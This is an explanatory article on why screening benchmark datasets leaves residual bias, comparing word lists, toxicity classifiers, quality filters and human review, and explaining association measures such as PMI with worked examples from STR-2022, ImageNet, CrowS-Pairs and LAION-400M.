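# Residual bias in benchmark datasets: why screening leaves some behind, and how creators disclose it

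## What attribute alignments are and why they count as bias

A benchmark dataset is a fixed collection of items, usually with correct answers, on which researchers compare AI models. An item may be a question with its answer, an image with its caption, or a pair of sentences with a score for how close they are in meaning. Many items describe people, sometimes offensively or unfairly. A caption may contain a slur, or one ethnic group may make up a far larger share of the people in arrest photographs than in the rest of the collection. Creators usually screen the dataset before release, which means they look for such material and remove what they find, but some usually gets through. The residue is the material that remains, and a disclosure is a published statement by the creators about what may remain.

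### Where the items come from

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* as a set of test data and a way of scoring that a research community adopts as its shared basis for comparing models. The comparison only works if everyone uses the same items. For that reason, *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) rules out enriching or re-editing the data afterwards unless the benchmark's own specification allows it, and asks for a standard split into training, tuning and testing parts. As a result, an offensive item in the release tends to stay there.

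Few dataset creators write all their items themselves. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes how this worked for ImageNet, an image collection that shaped a decade of computer vision. Its creators took their category names from WordNet, an older database of English words. They collected candidate pictures from search engines and the photo site Flickr, then paid about 49,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture fitted its category. A group that included members of the ImageNet team later counted 1,593 potentially offensive categories among the 2,832 for people that came from WordNet, according to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020). *Data and its (dis)contents*, by Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), connects this way of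 working to a preference for large datasets. Careful annotation by skilled people had come to seem slow and expensive, and the collections that replaced it are too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly.

Other creators generate their items, either by filling the blanks in a sentence template or by prompting a language model. *WarBias* (2026), a bilingual test for stereotypes about internally displaced people and veterans, consists entirely of synthetic text. It deliberately includes sentences that accuse these groups of crime, fraud or disloyalty, because it tests for those stereotypes. Such content is not residual bias, which covers only what creators meant to keep out.

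A dataset built for testing often becomes training material too. STR-2022 is a useful example because its creators also published a disclosure. In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) assembled 5,500 pairs of English sentences and scored each pair for how related its sentences are. The pairs came from seven sources, including tweets, book reviews, image captions, Wikipedia and machine-made paraphrases. They used the dataset to evaluate existing language models and to train better ones. In *SemRel2024*, Ousidhoum, Muhammad and colleagues (2024) then used all of STR-2022 as the English training set for a larger benchmark and collected new pairs for the test. The competition built on that benchmark drew 163 registrations and final submissions from 51 teams (Ousidhoum, Muhammad and colleagues, 2024, *SemEval-2024 Task 1*).

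Labelled data is costly, and published benchmarks are ready to use. According to *Datasets*, most benchmark creators do not intend them as training data, but practitioners still train on them, or pretrain models on them before adapting those models to another task. A flaw in a benchmark can therefore distort the scores of models tested on it and also shape the behaviour of models trained on it.

### Harm in one item and harm in the count

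An attribute is a property that a text, picture or label assigns to a person, such as an occupation, a trait or involvement in a crime. An attribute alignment is a statistical link in a dataset between a group of people and an attribute. Many alignments are harmless. For example, captions of people in Norway will mention snow more often than captions of people in Kenya. An alignment is undesirable if it demeans or stereotypes the group, or if it could lead a system to treat the group's members worse.

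The attribute need not be an insult. "Cheap" and "aggressive" are ordinary words, but they are negatively connoted when applied to people, meaning that they suggest something unfavourable without necessarily being offensive. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) counts even flattering generalisations, such as the "model minority" myth, as stereotyping.

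Suppose a dataset has 10,000 captions of photographs of people, and 100 of the captions contain a crime word such as "arrested" or "suspect".

| | Group A | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with a crime word | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Captions without one | 1,960 | 7,940 | 9,900 |
| All captions | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Crime-word captions expected by chance | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Group A appears in a fifth of all captions. If group and crime words were unrelated, group A would appear in about 20 of the 100 captions with crime words. It appears in 40, twice as many as expected. This ratio is the crudest of several ways to measure the link. Random variation would seldom push the count past 28, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

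Each of the 40 captions may be accurate and politely worded on its own. For example, a caption may mention that police arrested the man in the picture, which they did. To bring group A's share of the crime-word captions back down to a fifth, a reviewer would have to delete 25 of the 40, but could not tell from any single caption whether it should be one of the 25.

This is the difference between item-level harm, which is visible in a single item, and association-level harm, which appears only when someone counts many items together. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, made the same distinction for language model output. A single output can do harm if it contains a slur. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a model that makes its doctors male more often than any other gender, when nothing in the context calls for it, may do harm over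 thousands of outputs. Datasets can also contain harmful associations between individually harmless items. Paullada and colleagues describe a dataset for training toxicity classifiers, which are programs that flag abusive text, where words for queer identities occurred disproportionately in texts labeled "toxic". Even if each of those labels were correct, a classifier could still learn the link.

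### Representational and allocative harm

People who call a surplus of 20 captions a harm, even though nobody in the example has lost anything, usually rely on a distinction that Solon Barocas and colleagues made in 2017 between allocative and representational harms. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, explain it with a search engine that disproportionately shows advertisements about criminal records when someone searches for African American names. If this leads to discrimination against loan applicants, they suffer an allocative harm, because someone has withheld a resource or an opportunity from them. Even if no lender ever reacts, the advertisements perpetuate a racial stereotype, which is a representational harm.

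Allocative harm is the easier of the two to recognise. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides it into lost opportunities, such as being refused a job, and economic losses. A dataset can contribute to these harms only through a model that someone later uses, which may be why Rauh and colleagues found no benchmark of language-model harms that measured unfair allocation directly.

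Data can already contain representational harm, which Corvi and colleagues divide into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and different from everyone else, and treats their supposed shared trait as a sign of truly belonging. Demeaning language also sets a group apart and presents it as inferior, but without implying who truly belongs. Erasure disregards real differences between groups, for instance by denying that bisexual people exist. Erasure is hard to detect by counting, because a group that appears in none of the 10,000 captions has no alignments to count and would have no column in the table above.

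How much weight each harm deserves depends on how people use the resulting system. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) emphasizes representational harms, on the ground that vision and language systems do not typically allocate opportunities or resources. One of its examples is a search engine that returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". The argument applies well enough to an image tagger but much less well to a language model that sorts job applications. Benchmark creators seldom know which of these their data will help build.

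### Why a true association can still be unwanted

The captions in the example are accurate, and someone might reasonably say that accurate data needs no correcting. Ordinary text does reflect much that is true about society. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program derives for each word from the words that appear near it. The study measured how strongly each occupation was associated with women in embeddings trained on news text and compared this with women's actual share of the occupation in the United States. The actual shares accounted for 46% of the variation in the associations. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, likewise found in web text a range of biases that psychologists had documented in people, and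 described text collections as holding "accurate imprints of our historic biases".

Accurate items can still produce an inaccurate association. Each of the 40 captions is true of its photograph, but editors chose which photographs to print. If newspapers print arrest pictures of group A more readily than of other groups, the link in the data reflects editors' choices more than crime. *Datasets* uses "biases" only for incorrect associations, such as those that arise when arrests are used as a measure of crime, and "stereotypes" for associations that match the world but are thought to result from past prejudice. Undesirable alignments include both.

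Even if the association does match the world, it is weak evidence about any one person. In the table, 98% of the captions of group A contain no crime word. A captioning model that has learned the association may still lean towards "suspect" when a picture of someone from group A is unclear, and it will usually be wrong about a person who has done nothing to warrant the label.

Suresh and Guttag use the term historical bias for cases where perfectly measured and sampled data still leads a model to unwanted results, because the world the data depicts is itself the problem. For example, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, but that figure doesn't settle whether women should make up 5% of the results in an image search for "CEO". Google chose to show a higher proportion. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly says that historical bias occurs when a variable that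 matters for a task depends on a sensitive characteristic and in principle should not. Counting can establish that the dependence exists, but whether it should exist is a value judgement on which people will disagree.

Whether an alignment counts as bias also depends on how the data will be used. Suresh and Guttag note that gender and race can matter for understanding a patient's symptoms, so a medical system that ignored them could serve patients worse. A historian of stereotypes wants the associations that a captioning system should not have. This is a problem for the creators of a general benchmark, who have to decide what to remove before they know who will use the data. *Datasets* calls removing every cultural stereotype from language and images infeasible, and expects better results from interventions designed for one known application.

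### The statement in STR-2022

Abdalla and colleagues, who created STR-2022, list ethical considerations at the end of their paper. They explain that a person's racial or gender biases may affect their sense of how related two texts are. They write that they took care to avoid sentences from problematic sources and have seen no inappropriate judgements, but that "it is possible that some subtle inappropriate biases still remain". They advise users to check their own systems for such biases, whether or not those systems use STR-2022.

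The scoring method shows why they could not simply rule this out. Workers looked at four sentence pairs at a time and picked the most and the least related. Two workers judged each set of four, and each pair appeared in about eight sets. A pair's score is the share of times workers picked it as most related minus the share of times they picked it as least related, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If workers find a sentence about a burglary slightly more related to a sentence about a young man when the man belongs to group A, a few scores end up a little too high, even though nobody has written anything offensive and both sentences in each pair would pass any reasonable inspection.

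The paper's main quality check would not detect this either. The researchers repeatedly split the judgements into halves and compared the rankings from each, and the correlation averaged 0.84, which is high. That figure measures consistency, and a prejudice that most workers share increases it. All the workers lived in the United States, so they probably share some assumptions.

The creators give no numbers in the disclosure, not even how many judgements they examined, and do not name the groups they had in mind. A reader could take it for a formality, or for an admission that something is wrong with the data. It would be a mistake to prefer a dataset without such a disclosure, because benchmark documentation often covers how to use the data but omits its shortcomings and social impact, according to research cited by Eriksson and colleagues. The questions to answer are why creators who chose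 their sources with care, and saw nothing wrong in the result, still had to write the disclosure, and what prospective users of the data should conclude from it.

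## Screening items one by one, and what each method misses

STR-2022 relied mainly on carefully chosen sources, the lightest form of screening. Creators who collect items from the web usually go further and remove some of them, using word lists, trained classifiers, human reviewers or a mixture. These methods all judge one item at a time, and they all let some unwanted items through and discard some acceptable ones. They fail on different items, and some fail more often on text about particular groups. Before using any of them, creators must decide what counts as unwanted.

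### Writing the rule

A usable rule has to separate text that expresses a prejudice from text that reports one. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) wrote such a rule for Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, mostly books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. They score each passage from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A passage gets 0 if it mentions a stereotype objectively, 1 if it implies one, 2 if it states one openly but without aggression, and 3 if it promotes hatred or calls for violence. For example, a history book that reports what a newspaper wrote about Irish immigrants gets 0, while the newspaper article itself might get 2.

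Annotators had to disregard slurs when scoring, so that the score would depend on a passage's message and not its vocabulary. The scale also allows for options between keeping a passage as it is and deleting it. Arnett and colleagues propose keeping mildly toxic passages with a content warning and rewriting the worst ones.

### The ImageNet people categories

The ImageNet team started with a much simpler rule. In WordNet, each category name has a short definition and often synonyms. While building the collection in 2009, the team deleted every category whose definition contained the label "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This took almost no work because WordNet's editors had already labeled many offensive terms, but it missed those they had not labeled. Racial and sexual slurs remained as category names, and some other categories kept an offensive synonym.

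Ten years later, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed all 2,832 categories for people, which held about 1.18 million pictures, or 8.3% of the collection. Twelve graduate students from their department, who came from four countries, each received a sheet of category names and definitions and marked every category as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Sensitive labels were those that could hurt if someone applied them wrongly, which under the instructions included labels for race, nationality, religion, politics, gender and sexual orientation. The instructions also included negative labels such as "thief" and "underling", for which the test was whether the student would mind being given the label.

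To keep doubtful categories off the safe list, the researchers told the students to flag anything they were unsure about and set every row to "offensive" by default. The students flagged 1,593 categories (56% of the total), covering 600,040 pictures. This figure includes sensitive labels as well as offensive ones. The flagged categories include "orphan", "Anglo-Saxon" and "crossover voter", but not "vegetarian". Another dozen students would probably have flagged a somewhat different set.

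Judgments about which terms are offensive also change over time. WordNet dates from the last century, and some of its terms have become unacceptable since then. Yang and colleagues describe offensiveness as subjective and constantly evolving, call the remaining 1,239 categories only temporarily safe, and planned to let visitors to the ImageNet website report other offensive categories. This is feasible for a thousand or so category names but would be much harder for the pictures.

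A category with a harmless name can still be a bad one. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is a philanthropist, and often nobody can tell whether someone is Bahamian. A search engine will still return pictures for "Bahamian", favouring the most distinctive ones, such as people in traditional costume. The workers who then check the pictures tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows the named thing, so the category ends up consisting largely of stereotypical images.

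To find such categories, the researchers asked online workers to rate how easily each of the 1,239 names called up a mental image, on a scale from 1 to 5. They collected about nine ratings per name and required an average of 4. Only 158 categories remained, including "rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) but not "bookworm" (3.77) or "job candidate" (2.64). The researchers acknowledge that the measure is imperfect. "Daughter" scored 5.0, presumably because many raters pictured a particular daughter, although nothing in a picture distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

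Yang and colleagues announced a plan to remove the 1,593 flagged categories and recommended that people train image recognition models on no more than the 158. Most published ImageNet results would be unaffected because they are based on a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which are for people: bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver.

Some bias remained even in the surviving categories. The researchers had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 pictures from 139 of the 158 categories, those with at least 100 pictures each. On average, workers marked 6.2% of the pictures in a category as showing someone with dark skin, but the figure was 34.5% for "basketball player" and 66.4% for "rapper". A reviewer who looked at these pictures one by one would have no reason to remove any of them.

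### Datasets that need offensive items

Some benchmarks depend on the material that other creators try to remove. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains pairs of sentences, written by paid online workers, that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, a discovery is "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and in the other sentence the astrophysicist is male. A language model that assigns a higher probability to the stereotyping sentence in well over half of the pairs has probably absorbed the stereotypes. Running a toxicity filter over this dataset would delete the sentences needed for the test.

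Creators of such benchmarks screen for items that fail to measure anything. Nangia and colleagues collected 2,000 sentence pairs and rejected 490, for instance because reviewers could not agree that a stereotype was present or which sentence was more stereotypical. *WarBias* matched each stereotype about veterans or displaced people with a sentence meant to counter it, and revised 284 of about 1,000 items after review, in every case because the countering sentence was at fault. It also dropped 53 items about local political disputes to avoid stereotypes specific to one conflict.

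The written screening rule has to state the dataset's purpose as well as the unwanted content. The purpose also matters to anyone who pools many benchmarks to train a model. Nangia and colleagues collected their sentence pairs only for testing, and knew of no straightforward and effective way to reduce bias by training on such data.

### What model developers use

Most measurements of automatic filters come from pretraining datasets, the text collections from which language models first learn, because these are too large to review by hand. The findings carry over fairly well to benchmarks, because a benchmark creator who takes items from the web starts with similar text and can use most of the same filters.

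In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models, the newest from 2024, and found eight approaches to dealing with harmful text. Some developers chose respectable sources such as Wikipedia, or selected web pages that other people had recommended. Others used word lists, lists of blocked websites, toxicity classifiers, or quality filters that keep text resembling a trusted sample. A few involved people directly, and some only referred to an internal safety policy.

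The survey also found that disclosure had declined. The earliest models it covered had no filter for harmful content. After a much-cited critique of large language models in 2021, some developers published their filters and even the unfiltered data. Later reports tend to be vague. Google's Gemma report mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" but gives few details. The survey found no mention of such filtering for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

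Stranisci and Hardmeier could not tell from the reports what the filters did, so they ran seven of them: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in many pretraining datasets. A program found people's names in each sample and looked them up in a database of 10.8 million people built from Wikidata, which records gender, birthplace and occupation. The researchers could then count whose names the filters removed along with the text. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, 79% of them men.

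### Word lists

A word-list filter removes any item that contains a word on the list. It needs no training data, anyone can inspect it, and it runs quickly even on very large collections. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, needed about eight hours to index 634 gigabytes of German web text. Most searches of their indexes took milliseconds.

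The best-known example is the filter for C4, a cleaned-up portion of Common Crawl that developers used to train several well-known language models. Its creators removed every document containing any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". Dodge and colleagues examined the result in 2021 and found that the filter had removed more than obscenity. Arnett and colleagues summarise this and a related study as showing that blocking pornographic content also reduced the amount of LGBTQ+ text and of text in African American English. A word list cannot distinguish obscene uses of a word from ordinary descriptive ones.

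Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the C4 list and a list of hate terms derived from the HateBase database. The C4 list mostly matched words about sex and nudity, but one of its five most frequent matches was "dick", which is also a man's name. The five most frequent matches for the HateBase list included "married to" and "of white", which suggests that many of the sentences it flagged were about weddings or paint. Word lists can also wrongly flag older text. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues often found the word "bitch", always referring to a dog or another animal.

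Word lists also miss a great deal of hostile text that contains no offensive words, such as "They should all go back where they came from." Lists of blocked websites work reasonably well against pornography, which tends to have its own sites, but they do little about insults on a general discussion forum.

Screening for a short list of unambiguous slurs is still worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort and the matches are easy to check by hand. Problems arise when creators delete every match automatically.

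### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people, or another model, have labelled as toxic or acceptable. It then scores each new text, and dataset creators remove everything above a threshold they choose. A classifier can flag a hostile sentence that contains no rude words if its training examples included similar sentences.

A classifier is only as good as its labels, and those labels may involve little human work. Arnett and colleagues had people annotate about 15 passages by their 0-to-3 rule, then used these to choose and instruct a language model, Llama 3.1. It labelled two million passages, and they trained their own small classifier on about 640,000 of them. This made labelling affordable at that scale, but the classifier inherits any quirk of the language model. The models they tried, which much stronger ones have since replaced, flagged almost any description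 of a violent event.

Classifiers also do badly on text unlike their training examples. When Arnett and colleagues ran an existing classifier for modern web text on historical documents, it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and to passages with words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors made it perform even worse. Similar problems are likely with legal, medical or historical benchmark items, so it is worth testing a classifier on a few hundred of them first.

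Two classifiers may also disagree about the same text. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared Perspective API, a web service that scores toxicity, with two free programs, profanity-check and a FastText classifier that the creators of the pretraining dataset Dolma had used. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences at the chosen threshold. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of these, and FastText 77%. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences in all and profanity-check 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did.

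That overlap comes to about 950 sentences, so the two programs together flagged roughly 3,860. A creator who ran only FastText would have removed about 69% of these, and one who ran only profanity-check about 56%. Nobody checked the sentences by hand, so the comparison cannot show which program was right when they disagreed. Because their results differ this much, creators who write "we applied a toxicity classifier" tell readers very little unless they also name the classifier and the threshold.

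### Quality filters

A quality filter is also a classifier, but its creators train it to recognise good text instead of bad. They train it to tell a small set of documents they trust from a set of ordinary web pages, then keep the web pages that score highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026) reports that this filtering improves a model's performance on later tasks, though it does not necessarily make the model better at predicting text like the trusted documents. Some developers may hope that the method also removes toxic text, since toxic text is often badly written.

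Stranisci and Hardmeier's results contradict this. They trained one quality filter with Wikipedia articles as the trusted text and another with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They then checked how many of the sentences flagged by the word lists and toxicity classifiers each filter kept.

| Trusted text | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept |
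|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% (93.5% in the paper's text) |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% |

Both filters kept flagged sentences more often than other sentences. The OpenWebText filter removed nearly half of the sample, and the share of flagged sentences in the remainder was about a quarter higher than before. The Wikipedia filter raised the share by between 6% and 10%, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct.

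This may be because these filters judge whole documents by their general style. A well-edited news report that quotes a racist insult looks more like Wikipedia than a garbled page of product listings does. The word lists also flag some harmless sentences, so the exact percentages mean little. Even so, creators should not count a quality filter as screening for harmful content.

### Whose names disappear

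The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples. They use "post-colonial" for people from outside the West and for members of certain minorities within it, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
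| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and classifiers systematically remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The gap is wide for three of these five filters. For example, profanity-check removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. Perspective had hardly any gap, and with the HateBase list, a person's origin seems to matter at least as much as gender. The quality filters removed mentions of men more often.

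Part of the gap comes from pornography. Among the Western women named in the text that the word lists and classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Men's occupations in the removed text were much the same as in the rest. Many creators would want to remove pornographic pages, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that doing so is not necessarily bad.

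The effect on the whole dataset is smaller than the ratios suggest. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and about 21.2% after filtering with the C4 list, which removed more than any other word list or classifier. The shortage of women in the original web pages is a far larger problem than the filter. But the study could count only people prominent enough for Wikidata, and it does not cover text about a group in general or text in a group's dialect. The C4 findings suggest that word lists do the most damage to such text.

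Before deleting the flagged items, a benchmark creator can easily count how many of them mention each group that matters for the dataset, and compare those counts with the counts for the remaining items. If one group would lose far more items than the others, the creator should look at a sample of its flagged items before deleting anything.

### Human review

Unlike a word list, a human reviewer can use context, and review by hand is often the best method for a dataset of a few thousand items. In CrowS-Pairs, five workers checked each pair, and the writer's opinion counted as a sixth vote. A pair stayed in if at least three of the six considered it valid and the workers who approved it agreed on the type of bias. Nangia and colleagues paid workers at least $15 an hour and warned them beforehand that the material could be offensive.

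Costs rise quickly with dataset size. If two reviewers each spend ten seconds on every item, a million items would take about 5,600 hours, or $83,000 at that wage, not counting time spent settling disagreements. Reviewing 100 million images would cost more than $8 million.

Reviewers also miss things. In *WarBias*, reviewers caught 80% of the deliberate errors planted in their review queue. These were errors in how items were built, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well people would spot offensive content. It may also be too high, because the reviewers got immediate feedback on these items and earned points for them. Two reviewers who each catch 80% would together catch 96% if their misses were independent. But reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things, so the real figure will be lower.

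High agreement between reviewers can be falsely reassuring. In the first round of the *WarBias* review, two reviewers of the same item agreed 83% of the time. But reviewers accepted about 90% of all items, and two people who each rejected a tenth of the items at random would also agree about 83% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.03, where 0 means no better than chance. The creators argue that alpha is misleading when nearly all verdicts are the same. They note that the same reviewers scored 0.89 on a task with more evenly spread answers, and that another statistic gave 0.80. They are probably right that the reviewers were not careless. Still, they treated a single rejection as a reason to check the item again rather than as a final verdict, which seems right whenever bad items are rare.

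A second review can also reject items that passed the first. Nangia and colleagues had workers validate a sample from CrowS-Pairs, whose items had already passed the same kind of check, alongside one from StereoSet, a similar benchmark. The workers accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items.

### How much a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 items, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are unwanted. Its creators run a filter that catches 90% of the unwanted items (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones (its false-alarm rate). Few real filters do this well on unfamiliar text.

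| | Unwanted | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |
| Left in the dataset | 500 | 975,100 | 975,600 |

Only 18% of the items the filter flags are truly unwanted, a share known as its precision, so it removes more than four acceptable items for every unwanted one. Precision is low because acceptable items outnumber unwanted ones by 199 to 1, and even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If 5% of the items were unwanted, the same filter's precision would rise to 70%, but it would miss 5,000 unwanted items.

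The proportion of harmful material varies widely between sources. An earlier study, which Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite, found hate speech on 2% to 6% of the Common Crawl pages it examined and sexually explicit material on about 2%. A benchmark drawn from edited sources will usually contain far less before screening, so most flagged items will be false alarms.

The creators can move the threshold. The table below compares three settings for the same million items, with invented but realistic error rates.

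| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Unwanted items left | Acceptable items lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.3% | 1,500 | 2,985 | 54% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| Low | 98% | 10% | 100 | 99,500 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes another 1,000 unwanted items, along with about 17 acceptable items for each. Lowering it from middle to low removes another 400, along with 199 acceptable items for each. The last few unwanted items look most like everything else, so removing each one means losing the most acceptable items. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic describe the same trade-off in a different kind of filtering. They scored pretraining documents for dangerous knowledge and removed those above a threshold, which they could change to trade safety against usefulness.

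Where to set the filter's threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. A creator with a million scraped captions can lose 20,000 of them without much harm, unless the losses fall mainly on one group. A creator with 5,000 expert-written medical questions may prefer a high threshold and a person who reads every flagged item. Such a review is manageable even for a million items. Reading all 24,400 flagged items at ten seconds each takes about 68 hours and could save most of the 19,900 acceptable ones. It would not catch the 500 unacceptable items that the filter never flagged. In a real dataset, the creators do not know that number and have to estimate it from a sample of the items they kept.

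A second filter helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the creators add one with the same error rates and remove any item that either filter flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, 50 unwanted items remain, and the loss of acceptable items roughly doubles to 39,400. If both filters miss the same items, all 500 remain. Most pairs of filters fall between these two cases.

In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used this method on a large scale. MONET is a collection of 103.8 million captioned images for training image generators. Removing small, unattractive and duplicate images left its creators with 121.1 million. They then dropped 1.29 million images missing from Re-LAION, a safety-revised edition of one of their sources. Next, they ran three detectors for sexual and other unsafe images, two public and one of their own, and removed another 1.19 million images that at least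 one detector flagged. This left 118.6 million.

The creators chose the rule to miss as few unsafe images as possible, and accepted false alarms as a result. One of the two public detectors gave borderline scores to many nude sculptures and paintings, which the creators then removed. The other rejected many images that were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe. The missing artworks would matter to a museum that wanted to train a model on art.

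As a final check, Aubin and colleagues took a few known unsafe images, looked up the 100 most similar images in the filtered pool, and found nothing harmful. This is good evidence about images similar to those few, but weak evidence about any other kind. The creators write that no filtering can guarantee perfect coverage, and they advise anyone who builds a product on MONET to also check the images it generates.

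## Measuring associations across the whole dataset

A filter that judges one item at a time cannot find group A's surplus of 20 crime-word captions in the example of 10,000. Finding it requires counting across the whole dataset, which takes a list of groups, a list of attributes, a way to recognise both in an item, and a rule for when a count is too high. People can reasonably disagree about all four, and the results depend on what they choose.

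### Two formulas for the same surplus

The simplest measure is the relative change against a baseline:

relative change = (group's share of the items with the attribute ÷ group's share of all items) − 1

Group A appears in 40% of the crime-word captions and 20% of all captions, so its relative change is 40/20 − 1 = +100%. Everyone else's share falls from 80% to 60%, a change of −25%.

Most studies of text use pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead:

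PMI(g, a) = log₂ [ p(g, a) ÷ (p(g) × p(a)) ]

Here p(g, a) is the share of items that contain both the group and the attribute, and p(g) and p(a) are their separate shares. In the example, 0.004 ÷ (0.2 × 0.01) = 2, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the PMI is 1 bit. A PMI of 0 means the two are unrelated, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of p(g, a) to p(g) × p(a). Many papers use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 for the same table. PMI is the logarithm of one plus the relative change, so both measures rank pairs in the same order.

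Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, also average PMI over all pairs of group words and trait words, weighting each pair by how often it occurs, to get one figure for a whole dataset. For the caption table, this average is about 0.0015 bits, which looks negligible. Crime words occur in so few captions that even a doubling barely changes the average, so creators should also look at individual pairs.

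Neither formula shows how reliable its result is. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, offer a simple remedy for comparing two groups. Subtracting one group's PMI from the other's gives the logarithm of a ratio of two rates, and its standard error can be estimated from the counts. In the example, 2% of group A's captions contain a crime word, against 0.75% of everyone else's, a ratio of 2.7. The standard error of its natural logarithm is roughly √(1/40 + 1/60), or 0.20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.0. With a tenth of the data, the counts would be 4 and 6. The ratio would still be 2.7, but the interval would run from 0.75 to about 9. Because that range includes 1, there might be no link.

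*Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) compares several association measures and finds that the difference in pointwise mutual information (PMI) between two groups is most sensitive to a change in a pair's frequency when the pair is rare. One extra caption raises a count of 40 by 2.5% but a count of 2 by 50%. A list sorted by PMI therefore tends to have chance pairings at the top, so researchers usually drop pairs below some minimum count.

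The formulas also detect only what someone has chosen to count. WinoBias, a benchmark of sentences about people in 40 occupations, tests whether models rely on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each occupation appears equally often with male and female pronouns, so Zhang and colleagues find a PMI of zero for every pair. The stereotypes are in the grammar, which links the pronoun to a person whose job fits the stereotype in half of the sentences and to one whose job does not in the other half. This design is deliberate, but counting words would also miss stereotypes that entered a dataset's grammar by accident.

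### The audit of LAION-400M

A program can search text for words that name a group, but photo captions often leave the group out, so somebody has to label the pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest example of this labeling. LAION-400M is a collection of 400 million web images with accompanying text, which developers use to train image models. It is far larger than a benchmark, but the method would work on a smaller collection too.

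The researchers could still download about 376 million of the images. A detection program drew boxes around 276.8 million people. The researchers discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human labels below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

To label perceived gender, the researchers had three vision-language models sort a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They kept 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, though for some "mixed" boxes two of the three were enough. They trained a small classifier on most of these and ran it on the whole collection. For perceived race or ethnicity, they used seven categories from earlier datasets. They searched the captions for related countries and terms to find candidate pictures, kept those on which all three models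 agreed, and trained a second classifier.

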